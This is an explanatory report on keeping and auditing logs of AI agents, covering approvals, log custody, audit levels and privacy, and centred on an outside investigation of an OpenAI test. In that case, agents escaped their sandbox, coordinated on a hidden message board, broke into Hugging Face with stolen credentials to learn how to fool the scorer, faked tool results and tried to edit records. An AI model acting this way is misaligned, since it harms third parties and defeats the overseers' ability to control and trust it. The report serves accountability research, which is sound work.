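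Vaid had usually planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to other work. Still, a test of an agent working alone may be weak evidence of how it behaves in a team, and auditors need a log that preserves what each agent read before it acted, including teammates' work and the labels on it. Groups of this size also occur outside experiments. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

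### What an approval click proves

After investigators work out what each agent did, they still have to judge the people. The caterer's log shows that somebody using Leo's account approved the order, but not whether Leo read it, understood it or could have known it was wrong. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records can't establish what an approver understood.

Frequent requests make approvals weaker evidence. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without a proper review. If Leo approves 300 orders a day and spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews take an hour and 40 minutes. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. If a log stores only "approved", an auditor can't tell from it whether the reviewer was careless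 or was deceived by such a summary.

A request for approval should show the exact action, the data involved, the sources that influenced the action and the limits of the agent's permission. The reviewer should be able to change the details as well as refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends this, and recommends asking for approval only for decisions that matter. For an audit, the company should also keep a copy of what the reviewer saw.

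Other records give indirect evidence of how carefully a reviewer worked. An auditor could check how long a request stayed open, how often the reviewer refused one, and how many were waiting. The company could also insert some orders with deliberate errors and count how many the reviewer caught. These measures are better evidence about the approval process than about any single approval. Recording an employee's every pause also amounts to surveillance.

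A log should record interruptions and corrections as well as approvals, because a person who approves few actions may still be supervising the agent adequately. The Singapore Consensus cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than newer users did, but also interrupted them more often.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Leo is in this position. His name is on the last approval before the harm, but his screen showed an ordinary order for two nut-free meals, and he had no access to the registrations.

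A detailed log can make this worse, because it may record Leo's approval to the second but contain nothing about the manager who decided that he should check 300 orders a day. To judge his part fairly, an investigator needs to know what information and how much time he had, and whether he could have stopped the order without being penalised. Some of that is in staffing records and interviews, not in any agent's log.

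Elish's argument doesn't excuse every approver. If the screen had shown a warning that the meal list was out of date and Leo had dismissed it, his click would be much stronger evidence against him.

### Human work that leaves no entry

People can lose credit as well as attract blame. If Rosa had corrected the meal list by hand in an ordinary spreadsheet, the agents' logs might contain the corrected list but no record of her work. An auditor might then conclude that the agents had produced a good list without help. Performance claims based on that conclusion may mislead customers who buy the same agents but have nobody to correct their output.

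In a more famous case, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof in October 2026 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee thought the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

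Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't identify whose ideas made the proof possible. A provenance record could help with part of this by logging which papers an agent opened while working on the proof. Moreau and Missier list crediting the originators of information among the main uses of provenance.

A log of what the agent opened would be much less useful for tracing ideas that the model had absorbed in training, because the agent could use them without opening anything. A paper the agent did open may also have contributed nothing. Experts in the field can recognise a borrowed method whether or not it appears in the log, so deciding who deserves credit still depends on them.

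### Who has to join the logs together

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends dividing the work of keeping an audit trail among three parties. This international report had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities, and its recommendations are not binding.

| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| Developers of agents | Build the logging, including records of how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it; give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them |
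| Deployers | Adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts |
| Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes results between them | Keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations |

This works best when one company runs everything. The conference organiser could reasonably expect whoever runs its planning system to link the planning agent's log to the registration agent's. But nobody runs an orchestration layer that covers both the organiser and the caterer. Each company could follow the Consensus in full and still be unable to show which version of the meal list the ordering agent read.

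*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share and explains why their logs are harder to combine when they share less. In some deployments, one organisation governs every agent. In others, several organisations join a shared environment under agreed rules, which could make someone responsible for combining the logs. In open environments, such as the public internet, agents meet without any central authority, and no single organisation can require the others to keep compatible records.

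The Consensus's advice on audit trails also gives no separate task to cloud platforms or the operators of outside tools. These companies often hold records that the agent's developer doesn't control, so they could provide a second record of what the agent did. The Consensus's list of what developers should log also omits what a human approver saw. If the company that runs the orchestration layer caused the failure, it would be assembling the evidence about its own conduct.

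Companies that know each other can settle much of this by contract. The organiser could require the caterer to copy the job number into every log entry, record a hash of each file its agents read, and keep a record of what Leo saw when he approved the order. That option isn't available when an agent deals with a stranger's agent it found online seconds earlier.

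## What happened when outsiders investigated an incident from an AI company's logs?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. The researchers learned much that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own records, but only after OpenAI had twice given them more data than it first planned.

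### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be beaten this way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

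Agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they also used flaws in the store to reach the internet. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

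Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about activity on the company's internal network, and the next day staff connected that activity to the intrusion.

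### Who investigated, and on what terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and describes their working conditions in unusual detail. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

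The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

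OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed details of how it trained the internal model and of the resets that interrupted agents' runs. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it, but readers cannot check this themselves.

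### Getting the right transcripts

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the raw chain of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators only about 285 of those transcripts, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts it had provided covered roughly 30% of the activity.

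After METR described this gap in its draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and about six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. "Well over" is a slight overstatement, because with one untraced message in 100, the true share from agents outside the set could be as high as 4.7%. Many transcripts also had small gaps, and METR estimates that they captured slightly more than 90% of the activity itself.

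The board was a second record for checking whether the transcripts were complete. The check could not cover messages that agents sent by other routes, but METR believes these were a small minority.

### How an AI model read the logs

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Further copies of the model studied the top-rated examples and a random selection of the others, then wrote up their findings. The investigators checked what they could of these write-ups, which came to well over a thousand pages.

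The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from tool results that happened to include the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The overall sequence of events is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact order of two actions a minute apart may not be.

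The model's judgement was a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and in another analysis it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the action.

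GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but says it might have missed a lie and cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled it.

Critics asked why the investigators hadn't used another company's model. A second model with different weaknesses would have been a valuable check. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts, or let the investigators run an open-weight model on its premises. METR's defence of using AI at all is stronger, because people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

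### What the logs established

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They shared credentials and working attacks, and assigned jobs to one another. While it was active, one agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came from it, directly or through other agents.

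The investigators could follow these chains because they matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Any agent could post under any name, so the names on the board alone would not have reliably shown who wrote each message. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from 19 agents.

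In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

### Where the investigators went further than OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report does not give the total number of agents involved, and it describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags immediately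 and passed.

The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| What the agent's reasoning showed | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Any interest in the scorer | 97% |
| Any interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89% |
| Learning about the scorer as the main motive | About 60% |
| Finding solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive | About 30% |

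AI models did this sorting. The investigators had no time to check it carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate in many cases. It is fairly safe to conclude that the scorer mattered to almost all these agents, but the split between main motives is a rough estimate. OpenAI's public summary, published on the same day, includes both explanations, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact.

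An experiment could have provided better evidence by telling new agents that the scorer checked only the flag, then seeing whether they still looked for ways into other systems. The investigators could not try this because they had no access to the internal model.

They also described the agents' instructions, which told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits the specific prompt.

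### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, contain tool results that an agent faked. The agents were practising ways to make a cheat look legitimate to the scorer. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, and it found no sign that agents were trying to fool human readers. The fakes probably have little effect on the main findings, which are based mostly on messages and written reasoning.

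The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. A more skilful fake would also be harder to find. METR argues that agents would probably have left signs of intermediate attempts before they managed anything so ambitious, and it saw none. The argument is reasonable, but METR did not search the message board thoroughly for such signs.

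The investigators learned of the successful fakes only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If they had stopped after the two days planned, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false. Readers in the experiments on altered records also missed many falsehoods, even though they knew to look for them.

OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with faked results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Perhaps the graders and monitors use different logs, or OpenAI did not count small tests. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't ask OpenAI about this.

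### Which records could the agents reach?

Agents often edited the logs inside their own workspaces. These edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. An agent could fake a new tool result, but METR found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry. METR cannot rule this out, because agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July.

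The copy of the message board is less secure because OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted the board. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed.

OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies had collected this information separately, so the matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

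Even Hugging Face's records were partly within the agents' reach, since they had gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. But the company published detailed evidence early. Willison (2026) linked to its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 28 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its full report. According to Forlini, the timeline includes specific lines of code, while OpenAI's report is almost all text.

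| Finding | Main evidence | Support from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Matching credentials, server name and outside account | Strong: Hugging Face found the same traces |
| The agents lost access on 13 July | Transcripts | Strong: Hugging Face reports cutting them off that day |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Transcripts and the message board | None: OpenAI held both records |
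| Most wanted to learn about the scorer | Chain of thought, sorted by AI models | None: only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning |

METR relied on the two companies' timelines for the technical details of the intrusion. Nobody could check its most original findings, about numbers and motive, against Hugging Face's records.

### How independent was the investigation?

Some critics object to calling the investigation "independent". OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and computing power, could remove text, and will decide whether to invite METR again.

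They also object that the investigation's scope left out the questions a regulator might ask first. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using such a board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The investigators had no mandate to judge these decisions, and they did not examine the week after 13 July, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's technical report covers both periods, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side.

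But METR stated most of these limits itself. OpenAI extended the visits and supplied most of the extra data METR requested, even though this exposed more misconduct. It also let METR publish conclusions that differ from OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI did not dictate them.

METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its investigators knew the report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. Investigators with a legal right to the logs would not have had to worry about this, because they would not need an invitation.

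## Who should keep the logs, who should read them, and at what cost?

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI invited it to. Before lawmakers could give outsiders a right to see such records, they would have to decide who stores them, who may read them and who pays. Whoever holds the logs may be able to alter them, or use them to spy on the people who appear in them.

### Where to keep the logs

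*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses ways for governments and the public to find out who uses AI agents, where and for what. One is for companies to keep activity logs. It is simplest for the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, often the AI developer itself, to keep them. That company already handles all the agent's inputs and outputs, so nobody new has to collect the data, and it could hand over the logs when a regulator asks.

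The companies that provide an agent's tools could also keep logs. A bank, for example, would record the payments an agent requested but not the email that prompted them. Chan and colleagues also suggest that tool providers could refuse agents that don't meet logging requirements. This would pressure companies to meet the requirements without a new law, but it might also push users towards a few approved suppliers, and an agent could avoid the check by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues would consider limiting such checks to high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

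Some agents have no company behind them, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented computers. The compute provider that rents out the computers could notice a very large deployment from the resources it uses and ask the customer to prove that they keep logs. The provider would not read the logs itself. Reading customers' data would be much more dangerous, because a handful of providers dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues compare monitoring all their customers to monitoring much of society. Neither approach would cover people who run agents on their own machines.

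Ojewale and colleagues suggest another option, a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. Each company could send a signed pointer to an entry instead of its full logs, along with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. An auditor who later obtained the full entry from the company could check it against the hash.

Finally, companies could send everything to the regulator as it happens.

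| Who keeps the log | Who could tamper with it | Who could spy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the agent | That company, until someone outside holds a checkpoint | That company, which sees the data anyway | That company |
| A compute provider | The provider, or a customer who controls the software on the rented machine | The provider, on a large share of all businesses | The provider's customers, through higher prices |
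| Tool providers | Each provider, but only for its own entries | Each provider, but only on requests to its tool | Each provider |
| An independent custodian | The custodian, or a company before it submits an entry | The custodian, if it holds full text; it learns little from hashes | Member companies or the public |
| The regulator | A company before it sends the data, or the regulator's staff afterwards | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy |

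Dividing the job among several parties avoids the worst drawbacks of giving it all to one. The company that runs the agent could keep the full text and send checkpoints to a custodian or regulator, while tool providers kept their own records. To hide a payment, the company would then have to falsify its log before the next checkpoint and persuade the bank to falsify its own record. The company could still destroy the full text, but the auditor could tell from the checkpoint that something was missing. Matching several logs would be extra work for the auditor.

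### What happened when a regulator built a central trail

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose a far more centralised design for the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Each exchange kept its own records, and regulators needed almost five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash". In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that would record every order for US shares and options from placement, through each broker and exchange, to execution or cancellation.

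The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016 and expected the exchanges to start reporting a year later. They missed the deadline, and in 2019 they replaced the contractor that was building the system. Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the part that identifies customers was not fully working until 2024. By then the system cost more than $200 million a year to run.

SEC staff used the trail to study the frenzied trading in GameStop shares in early 2021, but exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay for it. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the fee for each trade among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, and let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck the formula down in July 2025, finding that the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

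Opponents also objected to a government database of what every investor buys and sells. Investors who sued in Texas in 2024 called it an unconstitutional search. The SEC had already dropped Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth in 2020. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual American investors. Investigators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name. At the end of 2025 the trail was still collecting orders, but its funding and legality were in dispute.

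A central trail for AI agents would be harder to build. A share order has a few standard fields, such as price and quantity, while an agent's transcript may contain a medical letter or a company's source code. Chan and colleagues cite a more modest system as a precedent. The American regulator of futures and other derivatives collects identifying details only for traders above a certain size.

### A standard package for inspectors

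If companies keep their own logs, regulators need to receive them in a usable form. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes such a form to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is an individual's draft from May 2026 and expires on 24 November 2026.

In Sato's design, enforcement software sits between the agent and the things it can change. The software writes the log and signs a summary whenever a session ends, and neither the agent nor the people supervising it can switch this off. A regulator or accounting firm then receives a package that covers a stated set of sessions. It contains:

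- every session summary and log entry;
- the reasons behind the policies in force, and the reasons people gave for their decisions;
- every alert, and every attempt by the agent to do something forbidden;
- a hash of the whole package, with a signature.

The design has sensible protections. Inspectors can read the logs but not edit them, and their access expires automatically. The software also logs each grant of access. People who receive the alerts are not allowed to approve the agent's actions.

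However, the regulator can inspect the records only if the operator allows it, and the operator chooses which sessions the regulator may see. Sato calls the enforcement software "the sole source of audit truth", so all the evidence comes from software the operator controls. The draft requires operators to send summaries to an outside log only at the highest of its three levels. A law could fix much of this by requiring operators to open their records and letting the regulator choose the sessions. The draft also claims that its records satisfy Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act, but that paragraph concerns remote biometric identification and doesn't set a general test for agent logs.

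### What auditors need besides logs

Even a perfect package covers only what agents have already done. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what else an auditor might examine. With black-box access, the auditor can ask a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also retrain the model and study its internal activity. A third kind, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, covers the surrounding facts, such as source code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

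Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and report that none showed the problem. White-box access would let the auditor check whether the model's internal activity indicates if the user is liberal or conservative. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers this way.

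Retraining a model, sometimes on only a small number of harmful examples, can expose abilities that its developer suppressed but did not remove. An auditor can save time by using the developer's own test results to see what nobody has tested yet.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access. It calls this the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results show how the system behaves, with fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the other position, which explains why an auditor may need more than the minimum. METR lacked even the minimum in its investigation, because it could not run the internal model behind most of the agents.

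The case for white-box access also depends on how well tools can read a model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues accept that these tools are imperfect, and the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested added nothing useful to the transcript. For an audit of agents, the company's documents and test results may currently be more useful than the model's internals.

### How much confidence an audit can buy

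Readers of an audit report also need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some private documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
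| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to internals, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; all models, detailed logs, any process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
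| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all such companies, and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they thought the third might become possible in early 2027, with heavy investment. They describe the costs as very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies. These contributors know the work well, but their organisations could also gain from rules that required more assessments.

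The levels are useful because the word "audited" can describe very different degrees of checking. A company could truthfully advertise a level 1 audit even if the auditor had taken its statements almost entirely on trust.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product may miss a riskier system elsewhere. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An audit can go out of date within days if the company gives an agent a new tool or loosens a filter, so they propose that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes.

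Under one proposal, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Companies would then have less incentive to keep poor logs, because an "undecidable" verdict would no longer protect them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state regulator.

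Under the existing system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit. Independent measurements showed that 29% of their readings falsely put a plant within the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit would have cost most of them more, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

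- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- a technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of public programmes, Gujarat's regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

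The researchers introduced all four changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. AI audits also differ because nobody can repeat an agent's original run, whereas a second inspector can return to a chimney two weeks later and measure again. The closest equivalent would be for a second auditor to reread a random share of the same transcripts.

Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited how many plants an audit team could audit and how many years in a row it could audit the same plant. Auditors who cheated could lose their licence, but false reporting was still widespread. AI auditors may likewise need more than the usual safeguards, such as public lists of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits.

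Brundage and colleagues recommend such safeguards but accept that they may not be enough. Some financial rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and an auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Many of the experts also own shares in those companies.

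They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy, but do not choose between them. An insurer wants an accurate picture of the risks it covers, but may not care about harms that nobody can claim for. A levy resembles Gujarat's central pool and would not have to be large, since annual level 2 audits of ten companies, at $1 million each, would cost $10 million a year.

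### Can regulators use what they receive?

Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and distrusted the audit reports so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. A regulator that received every agent's log would be worse off, because reading a million runs a month, at ten minutes each, would take more than 1,000 full-time staff.

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a research body and cannot compel companies to hand over their logs. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had far fewer resources.

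AI models can do most of the reading, as they did for METR, but people still have to check the findings. A regulator with 20 investigators would probably learn more from 500 transcripts it chose at random than from a million it could not open. It would need the legal power to demand any transcript at short notice, and checkpoints to show that the company had not altered the text in the meantime. It would also have to pay enough to hire people away from AI companies, or fund outside auditors who worked for it.

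### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

The case against broad logging is that records can be used for purposes that the people in them never agreed to. This happened to ChatGPT users in 2025. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search its records for copies of their articles. On 13 May, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

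OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. Under the order it had to keep those chats, including ones that users had deleted because the contents were embarrassing or confidential. The order affected ordinary users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but not customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or businesses whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already set aside for the case. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a higher-ranking judge upheld the order in January 2026.

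The publishers had a legitimate need, since any evidence OpenAI deleted would have been gone for good. But a company's promise to use its logs only for safety audits doesn't bind a court. The surest protection is not to have the data, because no court can make a company hand over chats it never stored or has already erased.

### Privacy, and the limits of redaction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits logging, because a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A specific legal duty to keep logs can justify keeping some of this data, but the possibility that an auditor might want it one day is a weak reason to store every word. Chan and colleagues add that as people hand more of their lives over to agents, the agents' logs also become records of those people's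 lives.

The usual remedy is to store less. Ojewale and colleagues prefer to store metadata, such as the time of a message and the tool used, rather than the message itself. Where the full text is necessary, a company can keep it separately under stricter controls. Chan and colleagues would also vary what each reader can see. A researcher might see only totals, an auditor might see entries without names, and an investigator who showed a compelling need might see the identities in one case.

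Redaction makes some audits impossible. An auditor who sees only metadata cannot check whether a letter disclosed a customer's illness, and cannot compare how software treats men and women if the company has removed everything that indicates sex. Redaction may also fail to protect people, because a chat that mentions a rare disease, a small employer and a street can identify its author even without a name.

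### Stored logs as a target for thieves

A store of transcripts would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, since it may hold passwords, contracts and medical details. The best protection is to keep the full text only briefly, because deleted text can't be stolen. Chan and colleagues noted that in 2024 Google kept some customers' logs for only 72 hours under what it called a no-logging arrangement.

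Some harms appear only later. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. The agent's bias might become visible only after many decisions, and an auditor would then need logs from long before anyone had a reason to check them.

A company can reduce this conflict by deleting the text and keeping its hash. If the customer has saved a copy of an email, an auditor can confirm that the copy matches what the agent sent. The software has to add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and store that number separately. Otherwise a thief could recover something short, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched. The hash doesn't help if nobody kept a copy, and the company still needs a rule that stops deletion as soon as someone reports a serious incident.

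### Surveillance of workers

A log that shows who approved each payment also shows how fast each employee works and when they take breaks. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs to legitimise surveillance of workers, and want access to the logs to be auditable too.

An employer could replace reviewers' names in the logs with codes and give the key to someone outside the management chain, such as a data protection officer. Managers would see that reviewers approved 98% of requests within five seconds, but not which reviewers. An investigator could ask for a name after an accident. Using codes makes it slower to find a careless or dishonest employee, and in a team of three they would hide very little. A rule against using audit logs for discipline would protect people better, but an employer may have good reason to dismiss someone whose fraud the log reveals.

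### Trade secrets and visits in person

Transcripts can reveal how a company trains and instructs its models, so publishing them could help its competitors and sometimes people who want to misuse the technology. The company can instead let auditors read the records on site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They argue that confidentiality agreements and legal penalties could make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

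A company can similarly give auditors remote access to run tests on a model without letting them copy it. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a setup in which secure hardware protects both the company's model and the auditor's test questions, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

The public loses the chance to check the auditor's work, because other researchers can't reanalyse transcripts that stay on the company's premises. The company may also control how long the auditors stay and which searches they can run. This makes the choice of auditor even more important.

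### Proving a fact without showing the log

A company can reveal even less by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without showing the data. It could prove, for example, that each of the 200 emails behind a checkpoint has a valid approval, while keeping every recipient and attachment secret.

Such a proof can't reveal missing entries or settle questions of meaning, such as whether a letter was misleading. It also covers only what the auditor thought to check. METR's investigators could return to the transcripts and search them again, which is how they discovered that agents had faked tool results. With only proofs, they would have had to suspect the fakes in advance to find them.
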